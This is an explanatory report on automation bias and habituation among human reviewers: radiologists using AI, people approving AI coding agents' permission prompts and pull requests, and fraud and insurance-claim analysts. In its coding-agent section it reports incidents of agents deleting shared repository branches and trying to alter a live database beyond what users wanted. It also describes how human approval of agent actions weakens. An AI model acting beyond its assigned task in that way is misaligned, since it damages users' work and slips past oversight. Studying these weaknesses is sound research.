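Even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence that expertise doesn't prevent automation bias, but the experiment can't show how much harm the bias does in a screening programme. The experiment's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. If errors were rarer, the same behaviour would do much less damage, as the last column shows.

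However, people who rarely see a system fail may trust it more, so each error could be more persuasive than in the experiment. The radiologists also knew that their answers would not harm any patient. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have rated the same images without one.

The bias also occurs when people think the advice comes from a human. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Training may not remove the bias. In a 2026 trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the bias somewhat.

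Experience protected radiologists better in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without software that marked suspected ones. With the software, they took 24% less time and their hit rate rose from 88% to 97%.

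The inexperienced radiologists were certain that a harmless spot was harmless in 63% of readings without the software, but in only 23% when the software marked the spot. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 63% of readings both with and without the software. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to order follow-up tests for legal reasons even if they doubted the software.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the reader can check its output with little effort. A marked spot on a scan is easy to inspect, and an experienced radiologist can recognise a harmless bend in a vessel. A rating for a whole mammogram gives the reader less to check. This could explain why Dratsch's experts did worse than the experts in the aneurysm study, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

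Checking a marked spot also doesn't reveal a fault the software missed. The aneurysm study had few if any missed faults with which to test this. Many of its radiologists said they trusted that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little.

### Reports that AI drafts

AI can also draft reports for radiologists to edit, which can save them from dictating each one from scratch. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that drafts X-ray reports at a group of 12 American hospitals. It compared 11,980 reports written with a draft to the same number written earlier without one.

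When radiologists used the drafts, the average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use them showed no similar change over the period. Those who used the drafts seem to have edited them rather than simply signing them. Their edits amounted to about 31% of the draft's length in words for the typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays, though many of the changes may have been stylistic.

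Huang and colleagues found no loss of quality. Other radiologists reviewed 400 reports that had started as AI drafts and 400 that hadn't, without knowing which were which, and rated their clinical accuracy about the same. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without.

These checks would have detected a large decline but could have missed a moderate one. If 2% to 6% of examinations contain a major error, as earlier studies of radiology suggest, 400 reports would include 8 to 24 with one, and a 50% increase could easily look like chance. The later corrections cover only errors that somebody noticed, and both correction rates were below 0.15%.

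Still, drafts might save time without reducing scrutiny, because a radiologist who types less can look at the image for just as long. But a radiologist who reads the draft first may then look mainly for what it mentions. Huang and colleagues didn't track eye movements, so their data can't show whether this happened.

The same model could also change the order in which radiologists read scans. In a test, it ran in the background without showing anyone its results and screened 97,651 X-rays for dangerous collapsed lungs that doctors weren't expecting. It flagged 78, typically within 24 seconds of the scan, and 56 of those were real. Radiologists typically took 24.5 minutes to notify the patient's doctors. The model missed 9 of the 33 urgent cases, but if it had only moved scans up the queue, a radiologist would still have read those nine in the usual way.

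### When a shorter reading makes sense

The harm from a quick reading depends mostly on how many faults the AI clears by mistake. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found 1,202 cancers, 25 of them (2%) in scans the software had classified as normal. If a "normal" tag makes radiologists miss 45% of those 25, they miss about 1% of the cancers they would otherwise find. In Taib and colleagues' test, the software had missed 35% of the cancers, and the same change in behaviour led to about 11 more missed cancers per 100 in the test.

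It is therefore sensible for a radiologist to spend 16 seconds on a tagged scan if the software misses very few cancers and the saved time goes to scans that need it. PRAIM appears to have met the first condition. It's less clear whether it met the second, because the radiologists might have spent just as long on the difficult scans without AI. They also rejected about half of the alerts they saw, and it isn't yet known from follow-up how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

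The software's miss rate can also change between hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On past scans, the AI caught a larger share of cancers than the first human reader. But when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without using its results in patients' care, its scores were distributed differently, and they had to reset the threshold for calling a scan suspicious. Radiologists who relied on the original threshold might not have noticed the difference by looking at individual scans.

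When an organisation counts shorter readings as full checks, scans get less scrutiny than its records suggest. A programme might say that two people read every scan independently, even though both saw the AI's "normal" tag first. If both readers trust the tag, they are likely to miss the same cancers, so the second reading adds less protection than it appears to. Having one radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's verdict would preserve more independence but save less time.

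The 63.6% reduction in radiologists' workload in AITIC would disappear if about 2.7 times as many women came for screening. If even more came, radiologists would have to hurry through the scans the software couldn't clear, which are the ones most likely to contain cancer.

Radiologists may also get worse at the work they hand over to AI. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the study was short. If the decline is real, reviewers at a hospital that switches off a faulty AI may perform worse than they did before the hospital adopted it.

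## How repeated approvals weaken checking of AI coding agents

A coding agent does the work itself and leaves people to approve it, whereas AI in breast screening comments on images that a radiologist also reads. A developer describes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the code, edits files, and runs commands and tests until the job is finished. People can check the work before each command runs, and again before the finished code is added to the main program.

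In both checks, people approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition, and here the response that can weaken is careful checking. It overlaps with the low-prevalence effect, since people also learn from a long run of harmless requests that dangerous ones are rare.

### Permission prompts and pull requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. It can read and search files without asking. The user can allow the proposed action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

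Most of these commands are routine, such as running a test. But in incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another tried to alter a live database. Both agents went further than the user wanted while trying to do the job, not because anyone had attacked them.

An approval prompt may not make clear what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 user reports, gives the example of a setup script. The command to run it looks ordinary, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. In 80, the agent acted without asking, often because users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

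When the agent finishes, its changes usually go into a pull request. A reviewer sees which lines changed and can approve them, request changes or just comment. Reviewers can still fix a bug at this stage, but they can't undo a deletion that someone approved while the agent was working.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest test of permission prompts appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

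Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, judges each action. The table shows how the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and two of the inner cells, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
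| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

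Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation, but repetition during the session could explain at most that drop of 12 percentage points. Testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, and others may not have understood the commands.

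Repetition may not have caused the whole decline either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, since careful readers get through fewer prompts in the same time. Longer sessions may also have been more tiring, or involved tasks in which a dangerous command seemed less out of place. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group or how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command.

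The testers were also not working on their own projects. They lost nothing if a command wiped a test environment, so some may have seen little reason to object. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It also says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, so it had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss because of Anthropic's interest in the result, but the result depends on which commands were tested. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had wanted. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

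Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This suggests the prompts often fail outside the laboratory too. However, an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

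### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. The testers' low hit rate is much better evidence of carelessness.

When Claude instead presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. The contrast suggests that people push back when requests are rare and matter to them. A user may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, most of them about minor steps, while a single plan can determine hours of work.

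Plans and commands differ in more than how often users are asked to approve them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while plans give the user far more information. Plans are probably also wrong more often, because a short request leaves the agent a lot to guess. And users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. So the 39% doesn't show what share of bad plans users catch, or how much of the contrast comes from how often users are asked.

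Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the effect of asking for approval less often. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

| How the assistant asked | Average prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18 | 60% |
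| Only when a model referred the action to the user | 10 | 54% |
| According to rules the user had set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better checking. The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

But 18 prompts are probably too few to wear anyone down, and 39% of the actions were excessive, so people had no long run of harmless requests to get used to. Approval clearly depended on what the assistant asked to do. Among people who saw every action, 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

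As approval prompts multiply, asking users to review fewer of them could help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures illustrates this. If a user catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50, the user catches 11% over all 100. With a filter that cut the list to 50 prompts, the user would catch more overall as long as the filter kept at least two-thirds of the dangerous commands. The calculation assumes that repetition causes the decline.

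Many users already reduce the number of prompts themselves, with less regard to risk. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

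### Code that passes its tests

People also miss faults in finished code when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

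Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after one of these failures, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly, but those 11 tasks came from six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a failure.

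Showing participants what they had missed may have helped more. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had actually performed. They resolved 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, though practice could also explain the improvement.

### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in real reviews. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 GitHub users, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents between January and July 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

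| Measure | Periods compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the code | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

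Yu and colleagues also give change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but these figures appear to be wrong, because the rates for the individual tenths average about 8.9% in the first half and 6.7% in the second. Most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

Reviewers became more lenient towards agents' code but not towards human-written code. In January, they approved in 30.7% of reviews of agents' code and 37.8% of reviews of human-written code in the same repositories. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 percentage points higher.

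This makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, but Yu and colleagues had enough data to track only 26 reviewers over time. Human-written changes may also have become harder to approve if developers increasingly gave their simple jobs to agents.

### Better code, justified trust, backlog or habituation

Agents may have started to write better code. All the main ones received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They argue against this explanation on the grounds that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and that pull requests didn't get smaller. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and size is a poor guide to quality. Reviewers who also give the agents instructions may get better at it with practice, so the code could improve as they gain experience.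 *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes that introduced bugs declined over time, and suggests better models as one possible reason.

Reviewers may also have learned that the agents deserved more trust. Someone who has checked 50 changes and found few problems has good reason to spend less time on the next one, as long as it resembles the earlier ones. In the data, this learned trust looks much like habituation, because both produce more approvals and fewer comments.

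A growing backlog could have had a similar effect, because approving takes less work than refusing, as it does at the patent office. The median delay more than tripled, which suggests that reviewers had longer queues or gave agents' code lower priority. However, Yu and colleagues found no significant link between longer delays and approval.

They favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems for any reason has less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found that individual comments stayed at about 17 or 18 words and became no less specific. Reviewers who were approving out of habit might have written vaguer comments, but they might equally have written none.

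Reviewers request fewer changes both when the code has fewer faults and when they catch fewer of them, so the approval data can't show which happened. If reviewers at first requested changes to 80% of the faulty code and never to sound code, the halving of their requests could mean that missed faults halved, because there was half as much faulty code, or that they tripled, because reviewers caught half as much of the same amount. Habituation probably plays some part, given how people respond to permission prompts, but these data would look much the same without it.

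### Whether people still review agents' code

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend on GitHub, where the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. Both trends could be real if people review more changes but are more lenient in each review. The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code.

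*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests had no recorded review by a person or AI, though this largely reflects which projects use agents. In projects where both agents and people submitted pull requests, 28.9% of agents' and 34.5% of people's had no review. The counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each group. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of those on human-written code.

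He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the internal records of a software firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

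The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful work and approved most of the extra changes without comment. That fits a shortage of time better than habituation, which should have reduced the number of careful reviews.

### Review time and faults after approval

Agents' code seems to spend longer in review, despite the lighter checking. At the firm, pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjustment for size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The median wait for a review to begin also rose by 156.6%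 as AI use grew, according to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). None of these figures measures time spent reading.

Evidence is mixed on whether more faults get through. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-authored code was merged. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

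Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a fault in an earlier one. They found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Known faults therefore got past review more often in agents' code, but this doesn't show that reviewers had become less careful, because the code may have contained more faults to begin with. The data come from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved since.

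Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams went from their lowest to their highest AI use. That is hard to reconcile with the report's other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%, which would imply about 36% more incidents per pull request if the number of developers stayed the same. The figures probably come from different sets of teams.

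The 28.7% increase in bugs per pull request is more consistent with Faros' other numbers. But the average pull request also grew by 51.3%, so bugs per changed line apparently fell by about 15%. Bugs per developer still rose by 54%, because each developer was changing much more code.

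## What happens when automated alerts exceed reviewers' capacity in fraud and claims work

Banks and online shops handle too many payments for people to check each one, so a model scores every transaction for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Any score above a threshold creates an alert. An analyst then checks details such as the delivery address and the customer's history, and either clears the transaction or confirms the fraud. Checks for money laundering work in much the same way, except that a confirmed alert leads to a report to the authorities.

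Suppose a bank processes one million transactions a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent transactions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. This produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are fraud. Ten analysts working eight hours without a break would have about 26 seconds to review each alert.

The bank can raise the threshold so the model flags fewer transactions. The table shows the effect if scores follow the equal-variance model used earlier for airport screening. The last column applies the curve from the radiology section to the analysts, with a Dmax of 95% and an invented τ of one minute.

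| Legitimate transactions flagged | Fraud flagged | Alerts | Share of alerts that are fraud | Time per alert | Frauds never flagged | Frauds analysts catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10,890 | 8% | 26 seconds | 100 | 305 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 5,844 | 15% | 49 seconds | 151 | 452 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,697 | 41% | 2.8 minutes | 302 | 624 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 556 | 82% | 8.6 minutes | 544 | 433 |

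Moving from the first row to the third triples the number of frauds that no analyst sees. It also doubles the number caught, because analysts have time to recognise fraud in the alerts they review. Beyond the third row, extra time helps little, and each further rise in the threshold reduces the number of frauds caught.

The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the team. With twenty analysts, the bank would do best to flag about 0.2% of legitimate transactions, and the analysts would catch roughly 700 frauds.

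### A bank that capped its alerts

U.S. Bank paid a heavy penalty for limiting its alerts to suit the size of its staff. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US agency that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts they worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

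A cap like this effectively raises the threshold as volume grows. For some years the bank tested the cap's effect by having investigators review samples of activity just below the cutoff. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of these transactions had led to a suspicious activity report over the previous year.

That is a very high rate for cases the bank had chosen to ignore. If a threshold is sensible, few of the cases just below it should turn out to be suspicious. The suspicious half of the sample wasn't necessarily money laundering, but the bank had a legal duty to report suspicion. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead in April 2012.

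The bank also left many of the alerts it did generate unexamined. In a review of wire transfers in June 2013, the software had flagged over 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and the bank had examined fewer than 100. When it later looked back at part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million.

The authorities imposed a $185 million penalty, and FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. The caps may well have protected the time investigators spent on each alert. The regulator objected that the bank knew what it was leaving out and chose to do so rather than hire more staff.

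### How many alerts are false, and how long each one takes

Good data on ordinary banks are scarce. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that over 95% of alerts about money laundering and suspicious trading are false, but the true share seems to vary a lot.

At the institution described in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), 61% of the alerts from the old rule-based system were useful. A new AI pipeline raised this to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. By those figures, the three analysts received about 33 false alerts a month instead of 82, and about twice as many useful ones.

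This result is encouraging but covers only one month. A language model also wrote an account of each case to help the analysts. If "useful" means that an analyst confirmed the alert, persuasive accounts could explain some of the improvement.

The research review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a test at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Halving the reviews gives analysts as much time per case as doubling the team would. Whether the extra time justifies missing a fifth of the suspicious cases depends on how many the analysts were missing before.

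Time per alert is even less well documented. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes and calls the figure hypothetical. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, a simulation of Brazil's instant-payment system, assume a median of six minutes and say they know of no public source. The 10,890 alerts in the example would occupy 454 analysts at 20 minutes per alert, but only 136 at six minutes.

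A fraud team can have enough analyst time per alert on average and still leave half of its alerts undecided if analysts' hours don't match when alerts arrive. A Brazilian payment firm may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst decides in time, the money goes through, and the firm can't reverse the transfer. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the analysts' hours evenly over the day in their simulation, 52% of alerts expired without a decision. When they matched the same number of hours to the times when alerts arrived, 2% did.

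### Whether scores and explanations help analysts

Some of the best experiments with real analysts come from researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts judged past transactions from an online retailer. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanations listed the six details that had most influenced the model, such as the time since the customer's last purchase.

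A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design. The ranges below cover three methods of generating explanations.

| | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
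| 2021, with score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| 2021, with score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| 2022, data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| 2022, with score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| 2022, with score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

The analysts' hit rates look poor partly because they reviewed only difficult cases. The retailer's system automatically approved 82.1% of transactions and declined 3.2%, leaving the analysts the uncertain ones in between.

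The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but less accurate in 2021 and more accurate in 2022. The 2022 result deserves more weight because 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. In the 2021 test, half were fraudulent, far more than analysts are used to, and people who expect fraud to be rare will let much of it through. In 2022, the score led analysts to approve 81% of transactions instead of 72%, without lowering their hit rate.

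Most of the time saved in the 2022 experiment came from analysts passing fewer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each case passed on. With the score, analysts passed on 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision. The analysts' own time per decision seems to have fallen only from about 44 seconds to 38, and practice could explain some of that, because they always worked without the score first.

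Explanations slowed the analysts down and brought no measurable benefit. Explanations built from randomly chosen details worked about as well as real ones. Yet analysts were sure of their decision in 27–36% of cases with real explanations, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. The hit rate was about ten percentage points lower with explanations. A real drop of that size would matter, but this one may be chance because each condition included only about 75 frauds.

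### Deciding who reviews what

A bank with too few analysts can still choose carefully which cases each one gets. In an approach researchers call learning to defer, a system chooses whether the model or a person should decide each case. The simplest version sends people the cases the model is least sure about. It ignores the possibility that people also find those cases hard, and that some analysts are better than others at particular kinds of fraud.

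Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF that takes account of both, and of how many cases each analyst can handle. It works as follows:

1. A classifier estimates how likely each alert is to be fraud.
2. A separate model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given kind of case. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case.
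3. A solver assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, such as a day's worth, to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible.

Let c(i, a) be the expected cost if decision-maker a, who may be an analyst or the model, handles alert i. This is the chance of a miss times its cost, plus the chance of a wrongful refusal times its cost. Let x(i, a) be 1 if alert i goes to a, and 0 otherwise. The solver then minimises

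Σ c(i, a) × x(i, a)

on the conditions that every alert goes to exactly one decision-maker and that no analyst gets more alerts than their limit.

Assigning cases as a batch matters when good analysts are scarce. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. On case 1, Ana's expected cost is 1 and Ben's is 2. On case 2, Ana's is 2 and Ben's is 6. A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana, who is better at it, and then has to give case 2 to Ben, for a total of 7. If Ben gets case 1 and Ana gets case 2, the total is 4.

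In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with an existing method that gives each case to the best analyst still available. It did significantly better than that method in five of six scenarios. The published costs imply an average reduction of about 13% compared with assigning cases at random.

An earlier test shows that such gains can be fragile. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created a public dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts, because no large dataset of real analysts' decisions was available. They compared ways of assigning cases to analysts in 300 scenarios. With the full range of analysts, random assignment beat both methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes. In one typical scenario, the cost was 755 with random assignment, 789 with the best-planned assignment and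 918 with no analysts.

The researchers suspect that the past decisions included too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. Planned assignment did give the best results when the analysts had simpler habits, such as mostly following the model's score. A bank whose analysts rarely see a confirmed fraud may therefore gain more from choosing the right alerts for review than from deciding who reviews each one.

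Neither test shows what happens when a team is overloaded. The DeCCaF experiments always gave nine-tenths of the alerts to people, and in both datasets a simulated analyst's error rate stays the same however many cases arrive. In these methods, the manager sets the workload limit. If the limit is 1,100 alerts a day, the solver will assign 1,100 without accounting for how little time each one gets.

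Newer work relaxes these assumptions. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang and Rosewarne (2026) let people's accuracy vary with the work they have already done, and report better results than methods that treat it as fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for the harm of making cases wait, so an alert that is worth an analyst's time when the queue is short may not be when it is long. To use these methods, banks would still need realistic measurements of how quickly their analysts tire.

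Case assignment also affects how managers judge analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, their error rate may look worse than a weaker colleague's. The DeCCaF paper suggests giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide better data for assigning later cases.

### When the default is refusal

When an alert about a payment goes unread, the payment usually goes through, but at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, the easy decision was to deny the claim. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system called PxDx let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month.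 "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took doctors 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours. The case fits the idea that reviewers with little time choose whichever decision takes less work, but it is weak evidence that haste caused the refusals. Cigna built the process so that doctors could skip the file, and nothing in the reporting suggests that a growing caseload had displaced a more careful review. The count also covers only denials, so it doesn't show how often doctors overruled the software or how many denials were wrong.

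Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing that California law required it to examine each claim individually. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

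A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August dropped another plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, both sides asked for more time in a further *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the case can cover other patients or whether 1.2 seconds counts as a review.

Lawmakers have acted faster. In 2024 California passed SB 1120, which requires a qualified health professional, not software alone, to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. But doctors signed the PxDx denials too, so such a law protects patients only if someone checks how closely doctors review each case.

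Appeals could reveal wrongful denials, but few patients appeal. PBS News Hour, citing federal data, reported that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. An insurer that judges its accuracy by successful appeals can't tell whether most of the other denials were correct or most patients didn't know how to fight them.

### How unchecked decisions mislead the next model

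If a payment firm approves a fraudulent card payment, the cardholder usually complains and the firm learns of its mistake. But *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that if the firm blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was really fraudulent. Banks that look for money laundering have the opposite problem. Money laundering rarely has a victim who will notice the transaction, so a case that an analyst wrongly clears may never come up again. Insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate, as Revelas and Boldea note in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025).

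These gaps matter more when the organisation uses its past decisions to train its next model. In the example at the start of this section, analysts with 26 seconds per alert catch 305 of the 1,000 frauds. If nobody complains about the other 695, the bank's records list them as legitimate. The model looks perfect by those records, because it flagged every fraud the bank knows about.

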